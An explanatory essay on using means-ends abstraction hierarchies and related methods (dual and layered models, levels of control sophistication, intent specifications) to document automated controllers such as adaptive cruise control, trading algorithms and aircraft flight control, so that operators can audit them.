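# Means-ends abstraction hierarchies for documenting automated controllers so that operators can audit them

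## What an abstraction hierarchy is and what an operator can audit with it

An abstraction hierarchy describes one system at several levels, from its purpose at the top to its physical parts at the bottom. Links between the levels connect each item to whatever it serves and whatever serves it. Researchers first built such hierarchies for power plants, to help control room operators work out what had gone wrong during a disturbance. The same kind of description can document an automated controller, so that the person responsible for it can check what it is doing and why.

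A controller is the automated part of a system. It reads sensors, applies a control rule and commands actuators. The controlled process is what the controller acts on, such as a house, a reactor or a vehicle in traffic. The operator is the person who supervises the controller and can intervene.

### The operator's problem

A controller acts on its own readings and rules, and the operator usually sees only the result. For example, adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver chooses and slows the car to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. If the car brakes on a road that looks empty, the radar may have picked up a sign gantry, or the car may be braking correctly for a motorcycle the driver has not noticed. Both cases feel the same to the driver. The stakes can be far higher, as in 2009, when a false height reading led the automatic throttle of a Turkish Airlines jet to cut thrust on the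 approach to Amsterdam.

Bainbridge (1983), writing about process plants and flight decks, concluded that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005), in *Work Domain Analysis*, describe the division of labour behind this. Computer algorithms handle stable, routine conditions, and people handle unfamiliar ones for which nobody could have written a procedure in advance.

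To ask a useful question about a controller, the operator needs names for its parts. All figures in the table are illustrative.

| Part | What it does | Home thermostat | Adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Measure the controlled process | Hallway air at 18.5 °C | Own speed 110 km/h; 30 m to the vehicle ahead |
| Internal estimate | Combines readings into a picture of the process | Average temperature over the last few minutes | A vehicle in the same lane, gap closing |
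| Modes | Determine which rule applies | Day, night, off | Holding speed, keeping a gap, standby |
| Set points | Give the target values | 20 °C | 110 km/h; a gap of 1.8 seconds |
| Control rule | Turns estimate and set point into a command | Heat on below 19.5 °C, off above 20.5 °C | Slow down if the gap is too short |
| Actuators | Carry out the command | Switch that starts the boiler | Engine and brakes |

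With these figures both controllers act. The hallway is colder than 19.5 °C, so the boiler starts. Thirty metres at 110 km/h is a gap of about one second, well short of 1.8, so the car slows. The operator notices the work of the actuators, warm radiators or a braking car, and an error in any other part can produce exactly the same thing. (Simple controllers lack some of the parts. An old mechanical thermostat has no internal estimate beyond the bending of a metal strip.)

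### The five levels

*Coping with complexity* (Rasmussen and Lind, 1981) sets out a hierarchy of five levels. The second column below gives the newer names that Naikar and her co-authors use for them. The last column traces one example through a home heating system, from comfort down to a box on the wall.

| Level | Later name | What belongs there | Heating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Functional purposes | What the system is for | Keep the rooms comfortable |
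| Abstract function | Values and priority measures | Flows and balances that must hold, or criteria for judging success | Heat supplied matches heat lost |
| Generalized function | Purpose-related functions | General functions, whatever the equipment | Regulate room temperature |
| Physical function | Object-related processes | What particular equipment does, and its limits | The thermostat closes a contact below 19.5 °C and opens it above 20.5 °C |
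| Physical form | Physical objects | Objects, their material and location | The thermostat on the hallway wall |

The second level changed in content as well as in name. Rasmussen and Lind used it for flows of mass, energy and information, whereas Naikar and colleagues use it for the criteria for measuring the system's progress towards its purposes, which in a house might include the fuel bill. Anyone building a hierarchy has to choose between such sets of levels. Hugo (2015), in *Work Domain Analysis Methodology for Development of Operational Concepts for Advanced Reactors*, follows the later usage for a nuclear plant. The plant's purposes include generating electricity and ensuring nuclear safety. The second level includes the rated power output and the removal of decay heat, the heat that fuel goes on producing after shutdown. Lower levels include managing the connection to the grid, circulating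 coolant, and the primary coolant system.

Rasmussen and Lind argue that the upper levels are more than summaries of the lower ones, because moving up a level adds information about the principles by which the functions below work together. A complete inventory of radiators, pipes and valves, for example, does not include the fact that heat supplied has to match heat lost. This affects how someone can check the system. A thermometer measures temperature directly, but an ordinary house has no instrument for the heat balance, so someone has to compute it from other readings. Rasmussen and Lind make the same point about plants, where instruments can measure liquid flows and levels but energy flows have to be calculated.

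### Means-ends links, parts and steps

Means-ends links connect the levels. An operator follows them up to see why something is there and down to see how it is achieved. For example, the level above "regulate room temperature" gives its purpose, which is to match the heat supplied to the heat lost, and the level below gives the means, which is a thermostat opening and closing a contact. If the operator moves down to the contact, its "why" is to regulate temperature and its "how" is the device on the hallway wall. Rasmussen and Lind thought that an operator generally needs only three levels at a time, the process in question with its "why" above and its "how" below. The operator moves up to judge the effects of a disturbance and set priorities, and down to find its cause or another means of doing the job.

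An item can support the level above in several ways. It may carry out part of the function, as hot water in the pipes carries heat to the rooms. It may supply energy or material, as the gas main does, or it may hold some condition within limits. Rasmussen and Lind observe that automatic control systems often appear in the description simply as conditions of this sort. In their model of a conventional power plant, the steam system can transport energy only once feedwater is flowing. If the flow stops, the steam system is no longer a means of energy transport, even though every pipe is still in place.

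Suppose the thermostat hangs above a radiator. The hallway reads 21 °C and a bedroom is at 16 °C (again, illustrative figures). The contact is open, as the control rule requires at 21 °C, and the boiler is off. An operator who checks only the rule will find nothing wrong, even though the bedroom is cold and the purpose has failed. From the failed purpose, the operator can follow the links down to the cause. Too little heat is reaching the bedroom because the thermostat is regulating the temperature of the patch of hallway where somebody mounted it. In Rasmussen and Lind's general description of this pattern, requirements for proper function come down from the purpose, causes of malfunction come up from the physical parts, and the operator's task starts from the discrepancy between the two. An operator can audit that discrepancy with an abstraction hierarchy.

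Decomposition divides a whole into parts, for instance a boiler into burner, heat exchanger and gas valve. This differs from the means-ends relation, because something can serve a system's purpose without being part of the system, and some parts don't serve that purpose. The boiler needs the gas main to produce heat, although the main is not part of it, while the maker's badge is part of the boiler but plays no role in heating. Rasmussen and Lind treat abstraction and decomposition as largely independent, but note that they tend to go together in practice, since people who think about purpose usually have the whole plant in mind and people who think about physical form are usually looking at a component. Analysts therefore often draw the two on separate axes, in a grid called an abstraction-decomposition space. Hugo reports a warning from Gavan Lintern, another writer on the method, that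 a hierarchy of nested parts alone will miss the system's means-ends dependencies.

A means-ends link is also not a step in a procedure. In an example that Naikar and her co-authors adapt from Kim Vicente, whose 1999 book did much to systematise the method, a furnace and a fireplace are structural means of keeping warm. Going down to the basement and lighting the fire are actions, and they belong in a task analysis, which describes what people do and in what order. The difference matters most when something unexpected happens. A task analyst who watches a household may record that the residents come in by the front door, but miss the day when they forget their keys and climb through a window. A description of the walls, doors and windows covers both days. The hierarchy has this generality because it leaves out events, so it can show how a thermostat could leave a bedroom cold, but not whether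 that happened last Tuesday.

### Where the method came from

Rasmussen's group worked at the Risø National Laboratory, which at the time did research to support nuclear power in Denmark. Naikar (2011), in *Cognitive Work Analysis*, recounts that the group began in the early 1960s by studying the reliability of reactor equipment and found that accidents still occurred with extremely reliable hardware. It then examined 29 nuclear accidents and 100 air transport accidents, and attributed about three quarters of them to human error. The people involved had met situations that the designers could not have anticipated. The group concluded that in nearly all cases they could have managed if they had known the actual state of the system. The group reached this conclusion already knowing the outcomes, and testing it would be harder.

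A field study helped support the levels with evidence. Six professional technicians talked aloud while they looked for faults in eight types of electronic instrument, and the researchers analysed 30 of the 45 recorded cases in detail. Together with a similar study at a power plant and other work on problem solving, the results suggested that people shift between thinking about a system's purpose and its physical parts, and between the whole system and its components, depending on the task.

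By 1981 Rasmussen and Lind were considering a control room with thousands of instruments and hundreds of alarms, each indicator tied to a single sensor. Operators cope by picking a few convenient indications as signs of the state of the plant, much as a driver judges cruise control by the feel of the braking. This works very well until a fault changes how the plant behaves and the familiar signs become misleading. Rasmussen and Lind proposed that a computer should organise the measurements by level, so that the operator could start from the overall function of the plant and search downwards.

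Naikar accepts Vicente's point that, at this stage, few of the group's concepts had been tested in rigorous experiments and nobody knew whether they would apply to other systems. Later experiments on displays partly addressed these gaps. Lind himself became a critic, and according to Hugo he argued in 2003 that the method had both methodological and conceptual problems. Hugo replies that analysts must adapt the method to each domain.

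The hierarchy is now the product of work domain analysis, the first of five phases of cognitive work analysis, a method for describing the constraints on work in a complex system. The second phase, control task analysis, identifies what has to be done, mainly using the decision ladder, a diagram of the steps from noticing a signal to acting. The other three phases are strategies analysis, which covers the ways of doing the work, social organisation and cooperation analysis, which covers who does it and how they share it, and worker competencies analysis, which covers the abilities they need. The first two phases are enough to document a controller for audit, because the hierarchy covers what the controller is for and what it depends on, and the ladder can show which steps belong to the controller and which to the operator. The remaining phases matter more to someone designing a team or a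 training course.

### Purpose, process and performance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) sorts what a person needs to know before relying on a machine into purpose, process and performance, three bases of trust that Lee and Moray identified in 1992. Purpose is why the designers built the automation and whether the present use falls within their intent. Process is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Performance is what the automation is doing and has done, including how reliably.

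Lee and See argue that trust based on only one kind of knowledge can be fragile, while trust based on several can be more stable. For example, a resident who knows only that the house has been warm all winter knows something about the thermostat's performance. If a fire in the hallway then warms the thermostat and the bedrooms go cold, the resident could not have predicted it from the warm winter, but someone who understood the process could have. Lee and See want trust to match what the automation can do, since too much leads to misuse and too little leads people to leave useful automation switched off. They also caution that making the information available will not alone produce appropriate trust. Much of their evidence comes from studies of trust between people, which applies least well to purpose, because a thermostat has no intentions and its purpose can only be that of its designers.

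An engineer can write a controller's purpose, and much of its process, into an abstraction hierarchy before the controller ever runs. The hierarchy can't record performance because it holds no events. It can identify which variable to compare with which limit, but the operator has to get the values from a display or a stored record. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *Design of Proactive Interaction for In-Vehicle Robots Based on Transparency*, cite Lee for the rule that designers should make purpose, process, performance and the system's history visible to the operator.

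### Live oversight and audit

Live oversight means judging the controller while it runs, in time to intervene. An audit happens afterwards and uses a stored record, the audit log, to establish what the controller did and why. Both can start from the same hierarchy but need different things from it.

A driver whose car brakes on an apparently empty road has perhaps a second or two, enough time to use one or two facts, such as which object the system is following and what its target gap is. More information can easily be worse. Wang and colleagues tested thirty drivers in a simulator with an in-vehicle robot that announced phone calls and warned of speeding, and concluded that drivers need different amounts of information for different tasks. The sample was small and the robot did not control the car, so the result is at most a reason for caution about showing drivers everything.

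An auditor may be an investigator or a regulator who was not at the scene, and may have weeks to read every level of the hierarchy and compare one braking event with hundreds of others. Because the auditor did not see the road, a log that holds only the brake command leaves them with less information than the driver had. They can trace the braking to a sign gantry if the log also holds the radar reading, the internal estimate, the mode and the set points, all timestamped by the same clock.

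A resident whose bedroom is cold at night can check the thermostat and turn it up. But the current reading doesn't help explain a surprising gas bill in March. For that, the resident needs a log of the set points and burner times for the whole winter. The log must also show who changed each set point. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the thermostat or a person caused the boiler to run all night.

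## Placing the controller in the hierarchy

Before filling in a hierarchy, an analyst has to decide whether it will describe the controlled process, the controller or both. This choice determines which questions an auditor can later trace through the hierarchy. For example, *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis* (Amelink, 2010) quotes the Dutch Safety Board's finding that the crew in the Turkish Airlines crash near Amsterdam did not know how the failure of the left radio altimeter was related to the automatic throttle. A hierarchy that lists the altimeter and throttle as two items of equipment could easily omit this connection, because an altimeter is not a means of producing thrust and the two are connected only in the controller's logic.

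Analysts have placed controllers in four ways. They have treated the controller as equipment, given it its own hierarchy, marked its responsibilities on a hierarchy of the process, or drawn a separate hierarchy for each control problem it solves.

### The controller as equipment

Rasmussen put automation at the two lowest levels in the examples in his 1986 book. For a washing machine, the physical function level describes what the pump and valves do, and the physical form level describes their configuration, weight and size. The heating system described earlier follows the same pattern.

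Such a hierarchy shows what the controller serves and which functions fail if it breaks, but little about how it determines its commands. This omission hardly matters for a thermostat, whose whole control rule fits on one line, but matters a great deal for adaptive cruise control. An entry such as "slows the car when the gap is too short" has no place to record the controller's internal estimate of the gap, so an auditor cannot find out how the controller came to measure a gap to a sign gantry.

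Vicente's definition of the work domain, as Amelink reports it, goes further and leaves out all automation along with the human operator. Amelink considers this unrealistic for vehicles. A modern car has computer-controlled fuel injection, and a drone has servos in its wings that correct their own position. Engineers take such modules for granted and build on them. Amelink calls them fixed automation and includes them in the description of the process, but excludes the automation still to be designed.

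An auditor can similarly separate automation that somebody may need to question from automation that everyone is content to treat as a working part. This division can prove wrong. If the fuel injection computer causes an accident, an auditor following the links finds it shown as a single component and has to describe what is inside.

### A hierarchy for the process and another for the controller

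The dual model describes the controlled process in one hierarchy and the controller in another, and links the two. Burns, Bisantz and Roth suggested the idea in 2004 after comparing models of naval sensor systems. Mazaeva and Bisantz (2007), in *On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis*, developed it in detail for a digital single-lens reflex camera. Their camera hierarchy contains the components under control, and their automation hierarchy contains the systems that move those components and set the exposure. Links connect the levels of the two hierarchies. A photographer who collects cameras checked their division of the camera into parts.

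A photograph of a snowy field can illustrate how the two hierarchies work together (this example is not from the study). In the camera hierarchy, the purpose is a faithful picture, which requires the right amount of light, and the shutter and aperture admit that light. In the automation hierarchy, the purpose is to set the exposure without the photographer's help, which requires an estimate of the scene's brightness from a light meter. A simple meter is calibrated for a scene that reflects a moderate share of the light falling on it. Snow reflects far more, so the automation shortens the exposure and the snow comes out grey. A photographer who searches the camera hierarchy for the cause finds only a shutter and an aperture that worked as commanded. To find the cause, the photographer has to follow a link from the shutter setting across to the automation function that set it, and then down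 to the meter.

Mazaeva and Bisantz also modelled the camera with decision ladders, which were the more usual way to represent automation. They drew one each for the automation, the photographer and the designer. The ladders showed how the automation's actions interleave with the photographer's during a control task. The automation hierarchy identified the subsystems and components that the automation uses for control, and connected them to its functions and purposes. Mazaeva and Bisantz concluded that operators need this information and that an analyst would not normally get it from a control task analysis alone. In the snow example, a ladder would show that the automation measured the light and chose an exposure before the photographer pressed the button, but it need not include the meter.

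The comparison covers only models of a single camera. It gives good reason to think that a hierarchy and a ladder contain different information. It would take an experiment to find out whether photographers would spot more bad exposures if they had both.

A dual model also needs a settled boundary between the controller and the process. The camera has one because the manufacturer fixed what the automation does before selling it, and a home thermostat has one because the resident adjusts only the set point. During design the boundary is still changing, and the analyst has to revise both hierarchies each time the designers automate something more. Burns, Bisantz and Roth therefore expected analysts to draw the controller's hierarchy late, after someone had specified how much to automate.

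### One hierarchy with responsibilities marked

Financial trading has no such fixed boundary. One trader may approve every order while another leaves the buying and selling to an algorithm, and both work in the same market under the same laws. The layered model therefore uses a single hierarchy of the controlled process and marks each item as the operator's responsibility or the controller's. Its main worked example maps two trading systems, in turn, onto a base hierarchy of trading.

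The base hierarchy leaves out the automation. The purposes at its top level are to make a profit and to obey the law and the market's rules. The abstract function level contains principles such as supply and demand, the balance of gains and losses, and the flow of capital. The general functions below it are buying, selling, obtaining market information and planning strategies. The two lowest levels contain little that is physical in the ordinary sense. One contains exchanges, orders, accounts and positions (a trader's holdings), and the other contains prices, volumes, times and costs.

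Basket trading uses little automation. The trader wants to hold many financial products in fixed proportions and buy or sell them all at once so that price movements don't upset the proportions. The trader downloads past prices, and an algorithm sorts them and generates a basket of orders. The trader then reviews the basket and decides whether to submit it. This happens only a few times a day.

Trend following uses much more. An algorithm reads live prices and buys a stock when its 50-day average price has risen above its 200-day average and an index of recent price movements is below 30, which traders take as a sign that the stock has been oversold. The algorithm then places orders in ten rounds, each for a random quantity between 400 and 800 shares. The trader may watch the trades but doesn't have to. The system can be stopped, but the trader can't change the buying criterion while it runs.

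| Level | Basket trading | Trend following |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Trader | Algorithm pursues profit; trader keeps the trading lawful |
| Abstract function | Trader | Algorithm balances gains and losses; trader handles ethics, laws and regulations |
| Generalized function | Divided between them | Divided, with buying and selling passing to the algorithm |
| Physical function | Divided between them | Divided, with the position left to the trader |
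| Physical form | Divided between them | Divided, with prices passing to the algorithm and costs left to the trader |

Both systems use software to handle orders and prices, so a list of equipment would make them look rather similar. The marks make the difference plain. In basket trading the algorithm has no part in the two highest levels, whereas in trend following it takes over half of the system's purpose. (A mark of this kind records who carries out the work. It can't make an algorithm answerable for a loss.)

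The marks also show which links cross from one party to the other. In trend following, the trader is responsible for the position, but the algorithm handles the market and order prices linked below it. Because those prices are the means of managing the position, the trader needs to see how the algorithm is handling them. An auditor can search a layered hierarchy for links like this one, where an operator is likely to have lost track of what the controller is doing.

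However, the base hierarchy leaves out whatever is specific to either system, including the basket of orders and the moving averages, so that it fits both. This omission is serious because an auditor who asks why the algorithm bought a stock at a particular moment will find "buy", marked as the algorithm's, but not the two averages that triggered the purchase. The analysts described those steps in decision ladders instead.

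The marks may also hold only for normal conditions. If a market crash disrupts trend following, the trader takes over observing, diagnosing and deciding what to do, while the algorithm still sets the details of each order. The analysts recorded this change on the ladders but gave each system's hierarchy only one set of marks. An auditor who applied those marks to a crash would blame the algorithm for the trader's decisions.

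The analysts based the marks on published descriptions of trading, time spent observing a company that makes trading software, and discussions with the company's traders. They could not observe professional traders directly because the industry is secretive. The published descriptions did not establish who keeps trend following lawful, for example, so the analysts gave the job to the trader, where the people they consulted thought it belonged. Two teams could reasonably mark the same system differently, so an analyst should record the reason for each mark beside it.

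### One hierarchy for each control problem

Some controllers are built from other controllers. An autopilot that holds altitude relies on an inner loop that holds pitch, and that loop relies on motors that move the control surfaces. Amelink encountered the difficulty this causes when he analysed the Total Energy Control System, an automatic flight control system that the engineer Lambregts developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

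Conventional systems of the time used two separate loops. The autopilot moved the elevator, the hinged surface at the tail that pitches the nose up or down, to control the flight path. The autothrottle controlled speed. The two interfered with each other, because an aircraft that pitches up to climb starts to slow down, and the autothrottle added thrust only after it had lost speed. Lambregts began with the energy of the aircraft instead, which is the sum of its potential and kinetic energy:

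E = mgh + ½mV²

Here m is mass, g is gravitational acceleration, h is height and V is speed. The rate at which this energy changes, divided by the aircraft's weight and speed, comes to

γ + a/g

where γ is the angle of climb in radians and a is the acceleration along the flight path. The controller compares the commanded value of each term with the actual one, which gives two errors. It uses their sum to set the thrust, since the engines determine how much energy the aircraft gains. It uses their difference, the error in a/g minus the error in γ, to set the elevator, since the elevator mainly shifts energy between height and speed.

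Suppose the pilot asks for a climb 0.03 radians steeper at the same speed (illustrative figures). The sum of the errors is 0.03, so the engines add energy. The difference is −0.03, so the elevator raises the nose and directs the energy into height. If the pilot instead asks the aircraft to speed up while descending, and the errors are 0.03 in a/g and −0.03 in γ, the sum is zero, so the throttle stays where it is and the elevator converts height into speed.

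Amelink mapped this system onto one hierarchy, using only the top three levels because he lacked the implementation details needed for the other two. He grouped the purposes under safety, production and efficiency, with goals such as passenger comfort and fuel economy beneath them. The generalized function level held the control diagrams, with their gains, limiters and switches. The abstract function level, between these levels, held the principles that explained the design of the diagrams. They included the energy principle and principles for stability, the response to turbulence, limiting sharp manoeuvres and deciding which command takes priority.

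This hierarchy recorded the reasons for many design features, but it held so many principles in one space that the energy principle, around which Lambregts had organised the design, got lost. Amelink also left out the links to the functions that coordinate the others, to keep the drawing readable. Omitting those links would be a poor choice for an audit. He then tried grouping the components into larger blocks, which brought the energy principle back into view but obscured the gains, the limiters and the other principles.

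His solution was to separate the control problems and give each its own hierarchy. He stacked the hierarchies in what he called levels of control sophistication.

| Level of control sophistication | Control problem |
|---|---|
| Coordination logic | Choose priorities and protect against unsafe speeds |
| Flight control modes | Follow the altitude, path or speed the pilot selects |
| Aircraft-independent control | Turn path and speed commands into energy commands |
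| Aircraft-dependent control | Turn energy commands into engine and elevator commands |
| Aircraft | Provide a machine that can fly |

The abstraction levels of purpose, abstract function and generalized function describe one control problem in different terms. A level of control sophistication contains a whole control problem, including all three descriptions, and serves as a general function for the level above. For instance, everything beneath the flight control modes can serve as a means of changing path and speed.

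The links help most with behaviour that looks like a fault. Suppose an aircraft is descending at minimum thrust when the pilot commands a large reduction in speed, and the aircraft levels off. Descending and slowing down both require the aircraft to lose energy, and at minimum thrust it can lose energy only at a limited rate. The system uses all of that capacity to slow down, then resumes the descent once the aircraft reaches the commanded speed. An observer who doesn't know this may conclude that the controller has dropped the descent command. In Amelink's single hierarchy, an investigator can trace the behaviour up from a limiter in the speed controls to a principle for sharing out the available energy, and then to an air traffic rule that limits speed to 250 knots below 10,000 feet. In the stacked version, the coordination logic determines how the energy is shared, so the investigator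 knows which control problem to examine.

Separate hierarchies can make designs look separate when they are not. The gains and limits at all the levels have to match, or the energy calculation no longer holds. Amelink later decided that he had gained little by splitting aircraft-independent from aircraft-dependent control, since the two are so strongly coupled. He advised analysts to place the boundaries where few interactions cross them.

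He also acknowledges that a link can connect the limiter to the principle it serves without explaining how the limiter achieves it. To understand that, a person has to know the control diagram. If an engineer changes the diagram, somebody has to work out again whether the link still holds. The published accounts also named the coordination logic, the most powerful part of the system, without describing how it worked inside.

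Amelink later used levels of control sophistication to design a control system for small drones, and then to analyse sailboat racing, which involves hardly any automation. He found the levels useful for tracking how automation at one level constrained those above, though he says they did not by themselves make the drone system less complex to design. Because he invented the approach himself, his cases can't show how well it would work for other analysts.

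### What each option gives an auditor

Suppose an auditor is investigating why a car braked for a sign gantry while adaptive cruise control was on. The answer the auditor finds depends on which hierarchy the manufacturer drew.

| Placement | What the auditor can find | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A unit that slows the car when the gap is too short | How the unit arrived at the gap |
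| Dual model | A link from the braking to the function that identifies a vehicle ahead, and down to the radar | Who was responsible for the gap in that mode |
| Layered model | That the gap was the controller's responsibility and the steering was the driver's | The control rule and the estimate behind the braking |
| Nested hierarchies | Which control problem the braking belonged to | Anything the separate hierarchies omit about the controller |

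The dual model is better for operators who must diagnose or repair the automation, because it explicitly describes how the controller works. The layered model suits systems whose division of labour varies, and it can help designers who are still deciding what to automate. The researchers who built the trading example gave this advice but did not claim that either model was better overall.

An audit usually has to establish both why the controller acted and whose job it was to prevent the result, so neither model is quite enough alone. If a team can build only one, the dual model is probably the safer choice. Anyone who knows the operating rules can add marks to a process hierarchy in an afternoon. A missing description of the controller is much harder to replace after an accident, when the engineers who wrote the control rule may have left the company or may speak only through lawyers.

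### A rule for choosing, applied to adaptive cruise control

An analyst can combine the options by answering four questions.

1. Might anyone need to establish why this controller acted as it did? If nobody will, enter it as equipment and stop there.
2. If somebody might, is its boundary with the process settled? Then give it a hierarchy of its own and link the two. If the boundary is still moving, begin with a layered model and draw the controller's hierarchy once the design is fixed.
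3. Does the division of labour change between modes or situations? Then mark the process hierarchy, with a separate set of marks for each.
4. Does the controller solve several control problems that interact at only a few points, and has the hierarchy become too crowded to follow? Then split it into nested hierarchies at those points.

The rule rests on a handful of worked examples, and an analyst with a good reason to depart from it should do so.

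For a car with adaptive cruise control, the engine computer and the anti-lock brakes can be listed as equipment. Other controllers rely on them, and a driver who wants to know why the car slowed down on an empty road has no reason to start there. The cruise control does need explaining, and its boundary is settled by the time the car goes on sale, so it gets its own hierarchy, linked to a hierarchy of the car in traffic. In the gantry case, nothing in the traffic hierarchy justifies braking, because there is no vehicle ahead and so no gap to restore. The auditor crosses from the brakes to the cruise control's hierarchy, finds the function that identifies the vehicle ahead, and follows it down to the radar.

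The division of labour changes with the mode, so the traffic hierarchy also needs marks to show who does what in each mode. Zhang and Lintern (2024) layered driving automation onto a model of manual driving in this way. For a simple system, a few items might look like this, though products differ.

| Item | Standby | Holding speed | Keeping a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel safely and lawfully | Driver | Driver | Driver |
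| Regulate speed | Driver | Controller | Controller |
| Regulate the gap ahead | Driver | Driver | Controller |
| Steer | Driver | Driver | Driver |

The entry most likely to surprise a driver is the gap ahead while the controller is holding speed. The controller is in that mode because it has detected no vehicle to follow. If the radar misses a motorcycle, the controller continues at 110 km/h and the driver is responsible for keeping the gap, but may well believe that the controller is keeping it.

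Amelink later advises keeping closely coupled control problems in one hierarchy. Adaptive cruise control fits that description, although his car example would split it between two nested hierarchies. The example has five levels of control sophistication: transport, navigation, driving, controlled locomotion and locomotion. He places ordinary cruise control at controlled locomotion, which covers the car's speed and direction, and systems that help to keep a distance at driving, which covers lanes, obstacles and other road users. Adaptive cruise control does both jobs. These are closely coupled because they use the same engine and brakes, and the controller switches between them whenever a vehicle enters or leaves the lane ahead. A function that reads speed limits from a map would be a better candidate for a separate hierarchy, provided that it affects the cruise control only through the set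 speed.

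## Choosing the levels and filling them in

Adaptive cruise control now has a hierarchy of its own, linked to the hierarchy of the car in traffic. The analyst still has to decide which levels it should have and what to write on each. The five levels from functional purpose to physical form are the usual choice. A shorter scheme, from research on trust, has three levels (purpose, process and performance). Intent specifications, which come from software safety engineering, use seven levels and record far more of the designers' reasoning.

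### Five levels as the default

The theory does not require five levels, but *Effective Use of Key Questions and Keywords for Work Domain Analysis* (Oh and Ham, 2018) concludes from earlier studies that five are enough for most complex systems that combine people and technology.

Purposes and equipment are usually easy to list, but the three levels between them are harder to tell apart. Oh and Ham suggest comparing the system with others. A generalized function probably occurs in every system with the same purpose, while a physical function is this system's own way of performing it. An abstract function applies to a much wider range of systems and often gives a value, a priority or a measure. For example, identifying the vehicle ahead is a generalized function because every adaptive cruise control has to do it. Picking that vehicle out of radar echoes is a physical function, since another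 manufacturer might use a camera.

For cruise control, the abstract function level needs both physical relations and criteria for success. Suppose the car travels at speed v, the vehicle ahead travels at speed u, and the distance between them is d. The distance changes at the rate

u − v

and the gap in seconds is

d / v

At 110 km/h, a distance of 55 metres gives a gap of 1.8 seconds. If the vehicle ahead is doing 90 km/h and the car doesn't slow down, after three seconds the distance falls to about 38 metres and the gap to about 1.25 seconds (illustrative figures). No designer could have changed how fast the distance shrinks at these speeds, but somebody chose the 1.8-second target. The entry should distinguish the two, because an auditor can only question the choice.

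### Where purpose, process and performance fit

Purpose, in Lee and See's sense, covers the functional purpose level and the criteria at the abstract function level, since those criteria define success. Process covers the physical relations at the abstract function level and everything at the levels below. Performance covers the present and past values of items at every level.

| Level | Purpose or process | Value now | Values over the past month |
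|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Purpose | Gap not safe | Gap safe for 96% of the time spent following |
| Abstract function | Both | Gap of 1.0 second, closing at 5 m/s | Shortest gap 0.7 seconds |
| Generalized function | Process | Following a vehicle 30 metres ahead | Four wrong identifications |
| Physical function | Process | Braking request of 2 m/s² | Strongest request 3.5 m/s² |
| Physical form | Process | Radar in place and aligned | Radar replaced on the 12th |

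Every row has entries in the two right-hand columns, and all of them describe performance. If an analyst made performance a sixth level instead, the links would stop making sense, because nobody could say what "four wrong identifications" is for or how the car achieves it.

The level a value belongs to also matters. If a supplier reports that the radar measured distance correctly in 99.9% of tests, that figure measures the performance of a physical function. An auditor can't infer from it how often the car kept a safe gap, because the software may have followed the wrong object even when the radar measured that object's distance correctly.

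On its own, the three-part scheme works well as a short briefing for a driver or a buyer. It has no links, so an auditor can't use it to trace a braking event to a component.

### The seven levels of an intent specification

An intent specification organises a system's engineering documents so that the reason for each decision is next to the decision. Leveson says in *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* that it needs only information that detailed specifications commonly contain, and that a text editor with hyperlinks is enough to write one. The last column of the table shows roughly how intent specifications correspond to the five levels.

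| Level | Name | Contents | Nearest of the five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Program management | Project plans, safety plan, progress | None |
| 1 | System purpose | Goals, requirements, constraints, hazards, assumptions, limitations | Functional purpose |
| 2 | System design principles | Physical and engineering principles behind the design | Abstract function |
| 3 | System architecture | Functions of each component, and its outputs for given inputs | Generalized function |
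| 4 | Design representation | Software and hardware designs | Physical function |
| 5 | Physical representation | Code and hardware | Physical form |
| 6 | System operations | Manuals, audit procedures, error reports, change requests | None |

*SpecTRM*, by Leveson, Reese and Heimdahl, describes an earlier version with only levels 1 to 5. The two outer levels extend the document to project management and the system's years in use.

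Each level describes the whole system, which engineers divide into parts within that level. Links between levels record the reasons for design decisions. *Application of a Safety-Driven Design Methodology to an Outer Planet Exploration Mission* (Owens, Herring and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a spacecraft landing on a planet. The hazard is touching the surface at more than 10 metres per second. It links up to the accident it could cause, damage to the spacecraft, and across to a safety constraint that forbids such a landing. The constraint links down to the decisions to fit a sensor that measures vertical speeds of up to 15 metres per second and to switch to a contingency mode if the speed exceeds 10. An engineer who later wants a cheaper sensor that measures only up to 8 metres per second can follow the links up to see which accident the change might lead to.

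Leveson's longer example is TCAS, the collision avoidance system on most commercial aircraft. TCAS estimates the positions of nearby aircraft from their transponder replies. If a collision looks likely, it displays an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units normally coordinate so that one pilot climbs and the other descends.

| Level | Item | Content |
|---|---|---|
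| 1 | Hazard H1 | TCAS causes or contributes to a near midair collision |
| 1 | Constraint SC.7 | TCAS must not create near misses |
| 1 | Constraint SC.7.2 | Reversals of a displayed instruction must be extremely rare |
| 2 | Principle 2.51 | TCAS normally keeps the same instruction throughout an encounter, but may have to reverse it if the aircraft lose contact and choose incompatible directions |
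| 3 | Reversal-Provides-More-Separation | The detailed logic for a reversal |

Further links connect level 3 to the code. A programmer who finds a routine that can change "climb" to "descend" can follow the links up from the code. Level 3 gives the logic that the routine implements, level 2 explains why a reversal is sometimes necessary, and level 1 gives the collision hazard that makes the routine safety-critical.

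The trace also shows a weakness in the requirement. Leveson calls the phrase "extremely rare" vague and untestable, and could find no definition of it in the TCAS documents available to her. An auditor with a record of five reversals in a year could not tell whether TCAS had broken the constraint.

Reversals were a late addition to TCAS. Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist (2010), in *Semantic Decoupling*, recount that the original design did not adequately cover the case where the pilot of the other aircraft ignores an instruction. Experts discovered this about four years after engineers finished the original specification and design. Correcting it required extensive changes, some of which introduced subtle errors that took years to find and fix.

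To limit this kind of damage, Navarro and her co-authors put the links in a matrix, with requirements as rows and design principles as columns. Engineers can change a requirement that has its own design principles without disturbing the others, but changing one that shares principles with others may force changes to those too. In cruise control, for instance, holding speed and keeping a gap rely on the same control of acceleration, so an engineer who softens the braking to make speed changes more comfortable also weakens control of the gap.

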